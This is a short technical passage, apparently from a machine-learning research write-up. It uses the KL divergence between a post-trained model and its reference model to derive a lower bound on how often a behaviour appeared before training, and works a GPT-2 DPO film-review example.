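It makes more sense to ask how often the base model shows the behaviour, and here the KL divergence does give a firm answer. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction $a$ of the post-trained model's answers and a fraction $b$ of the reference model's. Reducing every answer to "shows it" or "doesn't" can't increase the KL divergence $D$ between the models, so

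$$a \log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b} \le D.$$

Rearranging, and dropping a term that can only help, gives a minimum for the earlier rate:

$$b \ge \exp\left(-\frac{D + H(a)}{a}\right), \qquad H(a) = -a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a).$$

The DPO training that made GPT-2 write positive film reviews produced a divergence of 6.76 nats. If a feature appears in 90% of that model's reviews, it must have appeared in at least one in 2,600 reviews before DPO. Someone who sampled 10,000 reviews from the earlier model would almost certainly have seen it. At a divergence of 20 nats, the minimum drops to about one in 6 billion, too low to show whether anyone would have seen the feature before training.
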